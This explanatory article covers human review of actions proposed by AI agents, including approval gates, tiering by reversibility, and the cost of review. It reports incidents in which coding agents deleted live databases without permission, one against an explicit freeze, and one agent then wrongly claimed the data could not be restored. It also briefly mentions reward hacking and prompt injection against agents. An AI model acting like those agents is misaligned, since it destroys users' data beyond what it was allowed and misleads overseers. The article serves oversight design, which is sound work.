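# Human review of actions proposed by AI systems in high-stakes use

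## What it means to review an AI system's action before it happens

Human review of AI actions means making an AI system wait for a person's decision before it does something that matters, such as paying a supplier or accepting a change to a contract. It became a practical concern when companies connected language models to their payment systems, mailboxes and order databases. With access to payment software, a system that gets the refund policy wrong can send money as well as misstate the policy.

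Such a system is usually called an *agent*. It chooses and carries out steps with software tools, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it has finished or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent handling an expense claim transcribes each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may recognize that it has no information about the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

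Nobody writes out an AI agent's steps beforehand, which is most of the appeal. For the same reason, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Somebody therefore has to judge at least some of those actions as they come up.

### How a gate stops an action

The language model inside an agent produces text and cannot make a payment itself. Some of that text is a request to a tool, giving the name of an operation and its details. Suppose a retailer uses an agent for refunds, supplier orders and contracts. To request a refund, the model might output the equivalent of "refund, order 48213, $200, original card". Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request and either passes it to the payment system or doesn't. In their review *From Language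 Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe this as the model proposing, the harness mediating and the environment changing.

Review happens after an agent proposes an action and before that action changes anything. A *proposed action* is a specific step, with its exact details, that an agent is about to take. An *approval gate* is a point where that action waits until a person or a program allows it. The definition of a proposed action includes the exact details because a clerk who approves a $200 refund to the original card has not approved a $2,000 refund, or a $200 refund to a different card.

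Most gates send only some actions to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design with three stages. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then approve low-risk actions, and whatever is left goes to a human. At the retailer, a deny rule might block any payment above $100,000, an allow rule might approve every lookup of an order's status, and a clerk would review the rest. The $100,000 ceiling is a *hard limit*, a bound that software enforces and that neither the agent nor its reviewer can override in the moment. The *reviewer* is the person who approves, changes or rejects a proposed action. An *automated reviewer* is a program, often with another AI model inside it, that allows or blocks actions.

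If an agent is only instructed to ask before paying, the payment still goes through whenever the model fails to follow that instruction, so the instruction is not a gate in this sense. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, therefore favours controls in the surrounding system over written instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. It also recommends that the system refuse by default when the approval process breaks down, for instance because no supervisor can be reached.

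The timing of a review matters as much as its placement. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. For example, a wrong price is easy to fix in a draft contract, but fixing it after the contract is signed may take a lawsuit. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent asks only after it has committed such an action, the reviewer is merely being notified and no longer has control.

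### Before, during and after

Approval before execution is the strictest arrangement, and the only one that gives a person the chance to stop every mistake of a given kind. It also requires someone to spend time reviewing every action, sound or unsound. Approving a plan instead of its steps can save some of that time. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a setting called Plan Mode in which the user edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens. However, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. If every step is shown instead, Zhu and Cai note, an operator may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

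In live monitoring, the agent runs while a person watches and can interrupt it. Policy documents often call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop". It can work when an action unfolds slowly enough for someone to step in, but not when a transfer completes in a second.

As programmers gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action towards monitoring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a sign that they have stopped. That interpretation is plausible for code, which a programmer can run and test before release.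 But Anthropic cautions that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort, so the pattern is weak support for letting a payments agent run with monitoring instead of prior approval.

In review afterwards, a person inspects what the agent has already done, usually only a sample of it. This is too late to stop the agent from signing a contract, but it can show how often the agent goes wrong and expose a recurring fault before it has repeated many times.

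The remaining arrangement is escalation, in which the agent works alone and stops to ask for help. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and confidence below some threshold as typical triggers. Programmers can write the first two into the harness as rules. The third depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and some evidence suggests this estimate is informative. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to request permission. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Escalation alone is also a poor safeguard for high-stakes actions, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

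Organisations can mix these arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents run long chains of them. It recommends matching the form of oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval only as an agent demonstrates reliability. The retailer could reasonably review a sample of its refunds and require approval before every contract change.

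### How developers train the model

How much checking a proposal needs depends on how often the agent is wrong, which depends partly on training. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually put it through *reward-based training*, which makes it more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. In one version, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's responses, and training adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. If raters tend to prefer refund replies that are polite and cite the right policy, the agent's model will write more replies like that, most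 of which no person has rated.

In the other version, a program checks the result. This suits tasks such as mathematics, for which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple function that gives the model a positive reward if its answer is correct and zero if it isn't. For code, the check may be a set of tests that the program must pass. A developer could train a refund agent the same way in a simulated shop, rewarding it whenever it refunds the right amount on the right order. Nobody has to rate the results, so the model can practise on a very large number of cases. But the score covers only what the program checks, and a model may find a way to earn a high score that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

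### Older forms of the same problem

People have supervised capable machines for decades, and *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is one of the most influential accounts of why this is difficult. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. An operator who once ran the plant by hand becomes inexperienced after monitoring it for long enough, because skills fade without use. But operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual.

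Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Another problem is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. This applies with some force to AI.

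Despite this, aviation researchers still saw a need for the human. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council report on air traffic control, held that human experience and judgement remain necessary because no automation technology or designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment. The two positions are compatible, since a person may be indispensable for the unforeseen case and still be badly placed to notice it.

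In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, though much of their direct evidence on agents comes from programmers. The half-hour figure also does not apply directly, because a reviewer at an approval gate must decide on each item, while someone watching a control-room display does not have to. The more immediate dangers at a gate are *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

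Banks adopted review for a different reason, to guard against fraud and error by their own staff. Under the *maker-checker* rule, the person who enters a transaction may not approve it. Banking supervisors treat this separation as basic. In September 1998 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, issued the first internationally accepted framework for judging banks' internal controls. Principles on the Reserve Bank of India's website likewise call for a system of approvals and authorisations, and for banks not to give staff conflicting responsibilities. When an AI agent proposes a payment, it acts as the maker and the reviewer acts as the checker.

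### How much review agents get

A February 2026 study by Anthropic provides a rare measurement of current practice. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests from a model to a tool) from customers who build on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify each call from its context. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

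The 73% estimate of human involvement could be wrong in either direction. When the researchers checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none, so they treat the estimate as an upper bound. The method may also miss some involvement, since a customer's staff may check the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. "Involved in some way" is also much weaker than "approved this action". Involvement was lower on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

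The 0.8% figure is probably too low for a business like the retailer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Counting individual calls also lowers the percentage, because an agent that looks up the order, the customer and the returns policy before it pays a refund makes four calls, and only one of them moves money. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. The data date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common.

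### The retailer's numbers

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, in three classes. The *error rate*, the share of proposed actions that are wrong, is 0.5% in each class. A real agent's error rate would surely differ between refunds and contracts, but a single figure keeps the arithmetic visible. With no review at all, the average day looks like this:

| Class of action | Proposed per day | Cost of one mistake | Wrong per day | Expected loss per day |
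|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 900 | $200 | 4.5 | $900 |
| Supplier orders | 90 | $5,000 | 0.45 | $2,250 |
| Contract changes and large payments | 10 | $40,000 | 0.05 | $2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 5 | $5,150 |

Contract changes and large payments make up 1% of the actions but almost 39% of the expected loss. One of them goes wrong about once in twenty days, so a manager who watched the agent for two weeks might well see no such mistake. A *tier* is a class of actions that all get the same kind of review, so the retailer would have three tiers if it reviewed each class differently.

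A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong actions they stop, and their *false block rate* is the share of sound actions they stop. If a reviewer sees all 1,000 proposals and has a catch rate of 80% and a false block rate of 1%, then on an average day they stop four of the five wrong actions and about ten of the 995 sound ones.

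## Sorting actions by the harm a mistake would do

The retailer first has to list every action its agent can take. It can then put each one in a tier according to the harm a mistake would do. Refunds, supplier orders and contract changes are convenient classes for arithmetic, but an agent with access to the retailer's systems can do many other things, and some refunds are more dangerous than some contract changes.

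### Listing what the agent can do

The list should start with what the agent's access allows, whatever its instructions say. Suppose the refund agent logs in to the payment system with an account that finance staff also use to edit suppliers' bank details. Nobody intends the agent to edit bank details, but it can, so the action belongs on the list until someone removes the access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) has the bank declare which classes of action its agent may take, and treats the declaration as false if the agent's permissions allow any other class. A new tool or wider permissions can invalidate the declaration, so the list needs updating whenever the agent changes.

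In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on the blog of the database's host, Railway, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file on the user's machine. The token gave it access to everything in the account and let it delete the database, an ability that was easy to overlook.

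A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but a request sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since given software requests the same 48 hours, but at the time, a list that marked database deletion as reversible would have been wrong about the agent's request. Each entry on the list therefore needs to state how the action is carried out as well as what it is.

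### What to ask about each action

Most schemes sort actions first by whether anyone can undo them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because people can repair a reversible error, even if the repair takes time or money.

An action with an undo button may still not be fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: there must be a full record of that state, whoever is acting must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A refund meets only the first condition. The retailer knows what it paid, but the customer has received the money and would usually have to agree to return it.

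In practice, the retailer absorbs the loss from a mistake, which is tolerable for a $30 refund but not for a $30,000 payment. For many actions, reversibility therefore depends partly on how much money is involved. Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of text files, they recovered the old contents but lost anything someone else had written since the copies were saved. A retailer that corrects a wrong price by reloading yesterday's price list would also lose any other price changes made since then.

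The size of the loss needs a separate test, because a reversible mistake can still cause a large loss. If the agent wrongly locks a customer's account on the day of a sale, staff can unlock it in seconds, but by then the customer may have missed the sale. The estimate should assume a bad outcome for the particular request, use the actual amount involved, and include the effects of later steps that rely on the result. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

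Who bears the loss also matters. If the agent wrongly pays a refund, the retailer loses the money and somebody there may notice. If it wrongly refuses one, the customer loses the money, and some customers will never complain. A company that sorts actions only by its own losses will give wrongful refusals too little attention and have little data that would reveal the problem.

Actions that reach outsiders deserve scrutiny even when no money moves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but requires approval before it sends anyone an invitation. Waghmare and Sufi put intended disclosure to outsiders in the worst of their five classes, even when a backup exists, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. They classified 536 tools that 20 servers offer to agents. About 62% of the tools only read information. Of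 the 203 that change something, 115 went into the worst class, which also includes other effects that are hard to reverse.

Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools on offer, using a draft classification, while Anthropic's February study counted the calls that agents made, in a different population. Waghmare and Sufi's result sounds far more alarming than the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic judged irreversible, but the two are not directly comparable. An agent can have dozens of dangerous abilities that it seldom uses, and someone compiling the list from a week of activity would miss them.

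Some actions bind the organisation. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers later obligations, as agreeing to a contract or a sale does. Once the agent accepts a delivery clause on the retailer's behalf, the retailer can correct a mistake only with the supplier's consent.

The final consideration is whether one error would repeat across many cases. The retailer's 4.5 wrong refunds a day cost $900 if the errors are unrelated. But if the agent misreads a new returns policy that applies to a tenth of its 900 daily refunds, it issues 90 wrong refunds a day, worth $18,000, and by the third day the total has passed the $40,000 cost of a wrong contract change. A tier based on the cost of a single refund would not account for this. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar danger for companies that build many agents on one platform, where one overly broad set of permissions appears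 in every agent at once.

Other properties also affect whether review can help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes the time available, whether there is an independent way to check the result, and whether an adversary can shape what the agent reads. If a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it, the choice is between automating it and not giving it to the agent, because requiring approval would not result in a real review.

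### What the published schemes settle

The simplest scheme is in Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and simply run. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and run with an operator's knowledge. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person's approval.

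Read literally, the "or" in that last tier would require approval for every delivery update, because the retailer can't unsend one. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter still. As a baseline, it lets only read-only actions run without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and asks for stricter approval of financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The retailer's 900 daily refunds are all financial transactions, so under this baseline a person would have to approve each one, including those for $20, although the same page warns that sending everything to reviewers leads to rubber-stamping.

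*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. Unlike a plain list of tiers, this order determines what happens to actions nobody anticipated. Claude Code's permission settings are one implementation. The framework also sorts actions by reversibility and impact, which raises the question of how finely to sort them. Coarse classes delay safe actions, while very fine ones make the rules hard to maintain.

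IMDA's framework requires human approval for high-stakes actions and irreversible ones. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, which cover most of what a customer service agent does. Whatever the type of action, the framework also requires approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, or when an action exceeds a limit the user has set, such as on the size of a purchase. An ordinary refund could therefore need approval because it is the customer's fifth that week.

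In a worked example from the same framework, Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, scored each type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts once the employee who raised the ticket confirms, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

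Dayos thus bans agents from taking actions in its top tier, whereas AWS allows them with approval. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever the agent is capable of, and Dayos has done so. However, its decision to put access requests in the lowest tier looks doubtful. Dayos's reason is that staff can correct any error without lasting damage, but it puts changes to permissions in the highest tier, and granting an access request usually changes someone's permissions. If the agent gives the wrong person access to salary records, an audit two weeks later can remove the access but can't undo what that person has read.

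The human oversight principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus is broader than any of these. It lists an action's sensitivity as well as its risk and reversibility, and it lets each organisation choose its own mix of approval, monitoring and batch review.

All these schemes recommend sorting actions mainly by reversibility and the size of the harm, instead of reviewing every action the same way. None of them gives an amount at which a payment becomes high-stakes, which is reasonable because $5,000 matters more to a corner shop than to a bank. They are less helpful when the tests conflict, as with a harmless message that nobody can unsend. None of them has a separate test for whether the organisation or its customer bears the loss.

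### The retailer's list

The retailer could settle these points by sorting actions into four tiers. "Run" means the action proceeds without human review. "Check" means it proceeds and staff either get a notice or inspect a sample afterwards. "Approve" means it waits for a person to approve it, and "Block" means software prevents it. The amounts are illustrative.

| Proposed action | Can the retailer undo it? | What a mistake does | Tier |
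|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order's status | Nothing changes | Little, while the result stays in-house | Run |
| Draft a contract change for the retailer's lawyer | Yes | Wastes some of the lawyer's time | Run |
| Send a customer a delivery update | No, but a second message can correct it | Misinforms one customer | Check |
| Refund up to $500 to the original card | Only if the customer cooperates | Loses up to $500, many times over if the agent misreads the policy | Check |
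| Refuse a refund | Yes, if anyone notices | Costs the customer money | Check |
| Order up to $10,000 of stock from a regular supplier | Yes, until the supplier ships | Buys goods the retailer can't sell | Check |
| Refund any amount to a different card | Rarely | May pay a fraudster | Approve |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The record, but not payments already sent | Sends later payments to the wrong account | Approve |
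| Pay an invoice of up to $100,000 | Only if the recipient returns the money | Loses up to $100,000 | Approve |
| Accept a change to a contract | Only with the other side's consent | Binds the retailer to a bad term | Approve |
| Make any payment above $100,000 | Only if the recipient returns the money | Could threaten the business | Block |

Any action that fits no row, such as a $600 refund to the original card, waits for approval. Actions in the "Check" tier need checking at different times. Staff can inspect a sample of refunds the next morning, but a buyer has to hear about a stock order before the supplier ships it, because later notice is useless. If the supplier ships within the hour, stock orders belong under "Approve".

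A company would most likely get the table's row for refusals wrong, because refusals cost it nothing in the short run. The retailer should sample from all refusals, since a sample of complaints would miss customers who gave up. The table is provisional, because the cost of reviewing an action may still move it up or down.

### How sorting fails

Sorting actions by tool name is quick but unreliable. The same refund tool can send $20 to the card a customer paid with or $4,000 to an unfamiliar card. In a subtler case, an AI system helping Waghmare and Sufi rate tools proposed the safest class for a browser tool that searches a page, overlooking an option that makes the tool write its results to a file.

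Many tools come with hints from their makers about whether they only read data or may destroy it, but these hints don't settle how to sort the tools. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the hints with their own classes for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. For 20 tools, following the hints would have let an action run where their classes required approval, and for 41 it would have required approval where their classes let the action run. Their classes are also draft judgements. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, about half the ratings matched the draft and nearly all the rest were higher. The sample contained a large share of the harder middle classes, so agreement across all the tools may be better. Even so, an organisation should expect two careful people to sort the same list differently, and should record its reason for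 each tier it assigns.

A rule that describes exactly what may run and sends everything else to a person is safer than one that looks for signs of danger. For the retailer, the rule might allow a refund of up to $500, to the original card, on an order less than 90 days old. Standing permissions need the same precision. AWS advises against "wildcard" grants, in which a reviewer approves all future actions of a type whatever their details, because they remove oversight from the whole class. AWS also advises against leaving the sorting to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, since a customer's message could lead it to classify a large refund as routine.

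A limit on each action can also miss a large action that is split into smaller ones. If refunds above $500 need approval, the agent can pay a $1,500 refund as three refunds of $500 without approval. The split may not be deliberate, because an order with three items can easily produce three refunds, but the retailer loses the same amount. The retailer can apply the $500 limit to the customer's total refunds over the past month, and put a separate cap on the day's total.

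Steps that are harmless alone can also do harm in sequence. If an AI system changes a supplier's bank details to ones a fraudster supplied and then pays a genuine invoice, the money goes to the fraudster. The table therefore lists changing bank details under "Approve", even though the edit itself takes only a minute to reverse. Reading a customer's records and then writing to someone outside the organization is also dangerous, because the message could disclose what was in the records.

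Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for that second pair. Once an agent has read data in a session, any action that could send information out needs approval unless the destination is on a trusted list. They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained instructions an attacker had planted in material the agent would read. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing and 9 for one based only on severity. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the read/write rule.

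That is an easy improvement if it holds up. But all 11 extra catches depend on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible way to leak data, and the recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No one approved or refused the actions, so the test shows where the rule would pause an agent but doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent.

Sorting actions correctly doesn't prevent harm unless a gate enforces it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. As Fortune (2025) reported, Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. This in effect put every change to live data in the "Approve" tier. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was an instruction to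 the model, and no software blocked the model's command from reaching the database.

When asked about recovery, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data by hand. An agent's claim about whether an action can be undone is therefore poor evidence, both when someone is choosing the tier and after something has gone wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better recovery tools, a planning-only mode, and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. With the databases separated, an agent working on the development copy cannot reach or delete live data.

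## Deciding when review is worth its cost

Every review costs money, and most reviewed actions were sound anyway. If the retailer knows roughly how often its agent makes a mistake and what a mistake costs, it can work out whether reviews would prevent more loss than they cost.

### The basic rule

Let p be the agent's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L the loss from one wrong action. Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. Review reduces it by p × d × L.

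Against this stands c, the cost of one review, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. If f is the false block rate and B the cost of blocking one sound action, false blocks add (1 − p) × f × B. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a rule similar to this one for a program that makes predictions. The program hands a case to a person when the chance of an error times the cost of that error exceeds the cost of review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

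For the retailer, p is 0.5%. Suppose a review costs $3 for a refund, $10 for a supplier order and $60 for a contract change or large payment. Leaving false blocks aside for a moment, the sums for two catch rates are:

| Class of action | Loss from one mistake | Cost of one review | Benefit if d = 60% | Benefit if d = 13.6% | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $200 | $3 | $0.60 | $0.14 | Over 100% |
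| Supplier orders | $5,000 | $10 | $15 | $3.40 | 40% |
| Contract changes and large payments | $40,000 | $60 | $120 | $27 | 30% |

At a catch rate of 60%, only orders and contracts are worth reviewing. Reviewing all of them costs $1,500 a day and prevents $2,550 of losses. Reviewing refunds as well would cost another $2,700 a day and prevent another $540 of losses, which would turn a net gain of $1,050 into a net loss of $1,110. Better refund reviewers wouldn't help, because each review costs $3 and even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 per refund.

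Blocking sound orders by mistake reduces the net gain from review. If reviewers block 1% of sound orders, and each mistake costs $200 in lost sales and staff time, the net gain per order falls from $5 to about $3. If each mistake costs roughly $500, there is no net gain.

Solving the rule for L gives the smallest loss worth a review, which is about $1,000 for a refund and $3,300 for an order. Under the retailer's provisional tiers, orders of up to $10,000 would run with a check, but if a wrong order loses most of its value, the larger of these should wait for approval. The $500 limit on refunds looks stricter than necessary, unless large refunds go wrong more often than small ones, as they may well do if they attract fraud.

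Reviewers can be much worse than this. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a figure from research on how well people catch bad proposals, no review in the table pays for itself. The agent still can't safely run alone, because the retailer expects to lose $5,150 a day. Review with such a low catch rate is a poor way to reduce that loss, so the retailer needs better reviewers or another control, such as a cap on what the agent can spend.

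### When reviewers' time is short

The rule may call for more reviews than the staff can do. Yu and colleagues prove that if reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, the cheapest policy is to review those with the largest expected savings first, stopping early if no remaining review is expected to save anything. Each additional review then has an expected saving no larger than the one before it.

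Their proof assumes that every review takes the same amount of time. When some take longer, it is better to rank reviews by saving per minute. Suppose the retailer's $10 order reviews take 10 minutes each and its $60 contract reviews take 60. At a 60% catch rate, an hour spent on contracts prevents $120 of losses, and an hour spent on orders prevents $90. Reviewing everything in both classes would take 25 hours a day. With 16 hours available, the reviewers should check all ten contracts and then 36 of the 90 orders. If each contract took an hour and a half to check, they should start with the orders instead.

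Cases within a class also differ in how much they need review. A $9,000 order from a supplier with a new catalogue deserves attention before a $2,000 repeat order. In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) study how to prioritize cases, using the example of card fraud, where a bank's investigators can check only a few transactions. They trained a model to rank cases by expected profit given the investigators' capacity, and it earned more than the usual approach of predicting which cases are fraudulent and starting with the most likely.

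The value of review also depends on which reviewer gets which case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimated how likely each of nine simulated fraud analysts was to misjudge a given alert, then assigned alerts to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. This reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though real analysts may be harder to predict.

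Reviewers working through a ranked list tend to continue until their time runs out, and d may fall as they review more actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. The test set was 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. When a screening program sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no human data support yet. But some decline with load is very likely, and if it occurs, an unnecessary refund review costs more than $3 because it also makes the reviewer less reliable on the next contract.

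*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and risk tier, and pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load gets too high. This seems better than letting the queue grow, since tired reviewers can start approving actions without checking them properly, and no one may notice.

### Chow's rule

So far the retailer has applied one error rate to a whole class. It could do better if the agent could identify its doubtful proposals. C. K. Chow studied this problem in pattern recognition, and in 1970 published a rule for when a system should decline to classify something.

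In Chow's setting, an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and declining costs a fixed amount c. If the system is 90% confident, answering has an expected cost of 0.1. The system should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c, as Mozannar and Sontag summarise the rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If c is 0.2, the system needs to be more than 80% confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the decision depends only on whether confidence is above this threshold, so the system needn't know whether its confidence is 88% or 96%.

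For a refund, c is $3 divided by $200, or 0.015, so the agent should act alone only if it is at least 98.5% confident. For an order, the threshold is 99.8%. Both thresholds come from the retailer's own rule and assume a perfect reviewer, who catches every wrong action and blocks no sound ones. If the reviewer catches only 60% of wrong actions, the refund threshold drops to 97.5%, because review then stops fewer of them.

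If this rule's assumptions hold, no other rule has a lower expected cost. The difficult assumption is that the system can determine its true chance of being right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. An agent that reports 99% confidence on refunds it gets right 95% of the time would skip reviews that are worth their cost.

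Low confidence is only one sign of trouble. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which could reasonably go either way, from novel ones, where the system has seen little or nothing similar. A return that falls between two clauses of the returns policy is ambiguous, while one covered by a law passed last week is novel. In the novel case, the agent may be confident in the wrong answer.

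Yu and colleagues tested both situations. Their program used weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River would exceed 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They counted a missed warm day as equivalent to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equivalent to three. On the river where the program had trained, Chow's rule led to losses equivalent to 0.416 reviews a day, compared with 0.567 for a more elaborate method with six kinds of warning signal. When a missed day counted as only five reviews, the elaborate method led to slightly higher losses than no review at all.

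At ten other river stations, the program was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. For unfamiliar conditions, Yu and colleagues had set a fallback that treats the chance of error as at least 50%. It sent all days at all ten stations to a reviewer, and was the cheapest policy at eight of them, provided the reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. An agent in a new line of business could also start with every proposal reviewed until it has a track record. A business with thousands of proposals a day may have to start the agent on a small part of the work.

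### Learning to defer to an expert

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining to decide a case, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the expected loss of the person who decides next, and called this *learning to defer*. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which that person's expected loss is the same on every example.

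They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. At the retailer, a refund clerk may be a worse judge of a liability clause than the agent, in which case sending the clause to the clerk mostly adds delay.

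Mozannar and Sontag consider the case where all errors are equally serious and asking the expert carries no penalty. The best policy is then to hand a case over whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Their training method approaches this policy as data accumulate, but it needs a sample of past cases that includes both the expert's decisions and the correct answers. A retailer with few contract disputes may not have such a sample.

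One method trains the model and the handover rule together, so that a model of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert finds difficult. Alves and colleagues object that this leaves the model weakest on the cases it usually hands over. This objection is serious for a business with holidays and staff turnover, because the model has to decide those cases itself when the experts are away.

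Yu and colleagues show that handing cases to a human reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. In their river test, the break-even reviewer accuracy was 93%. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

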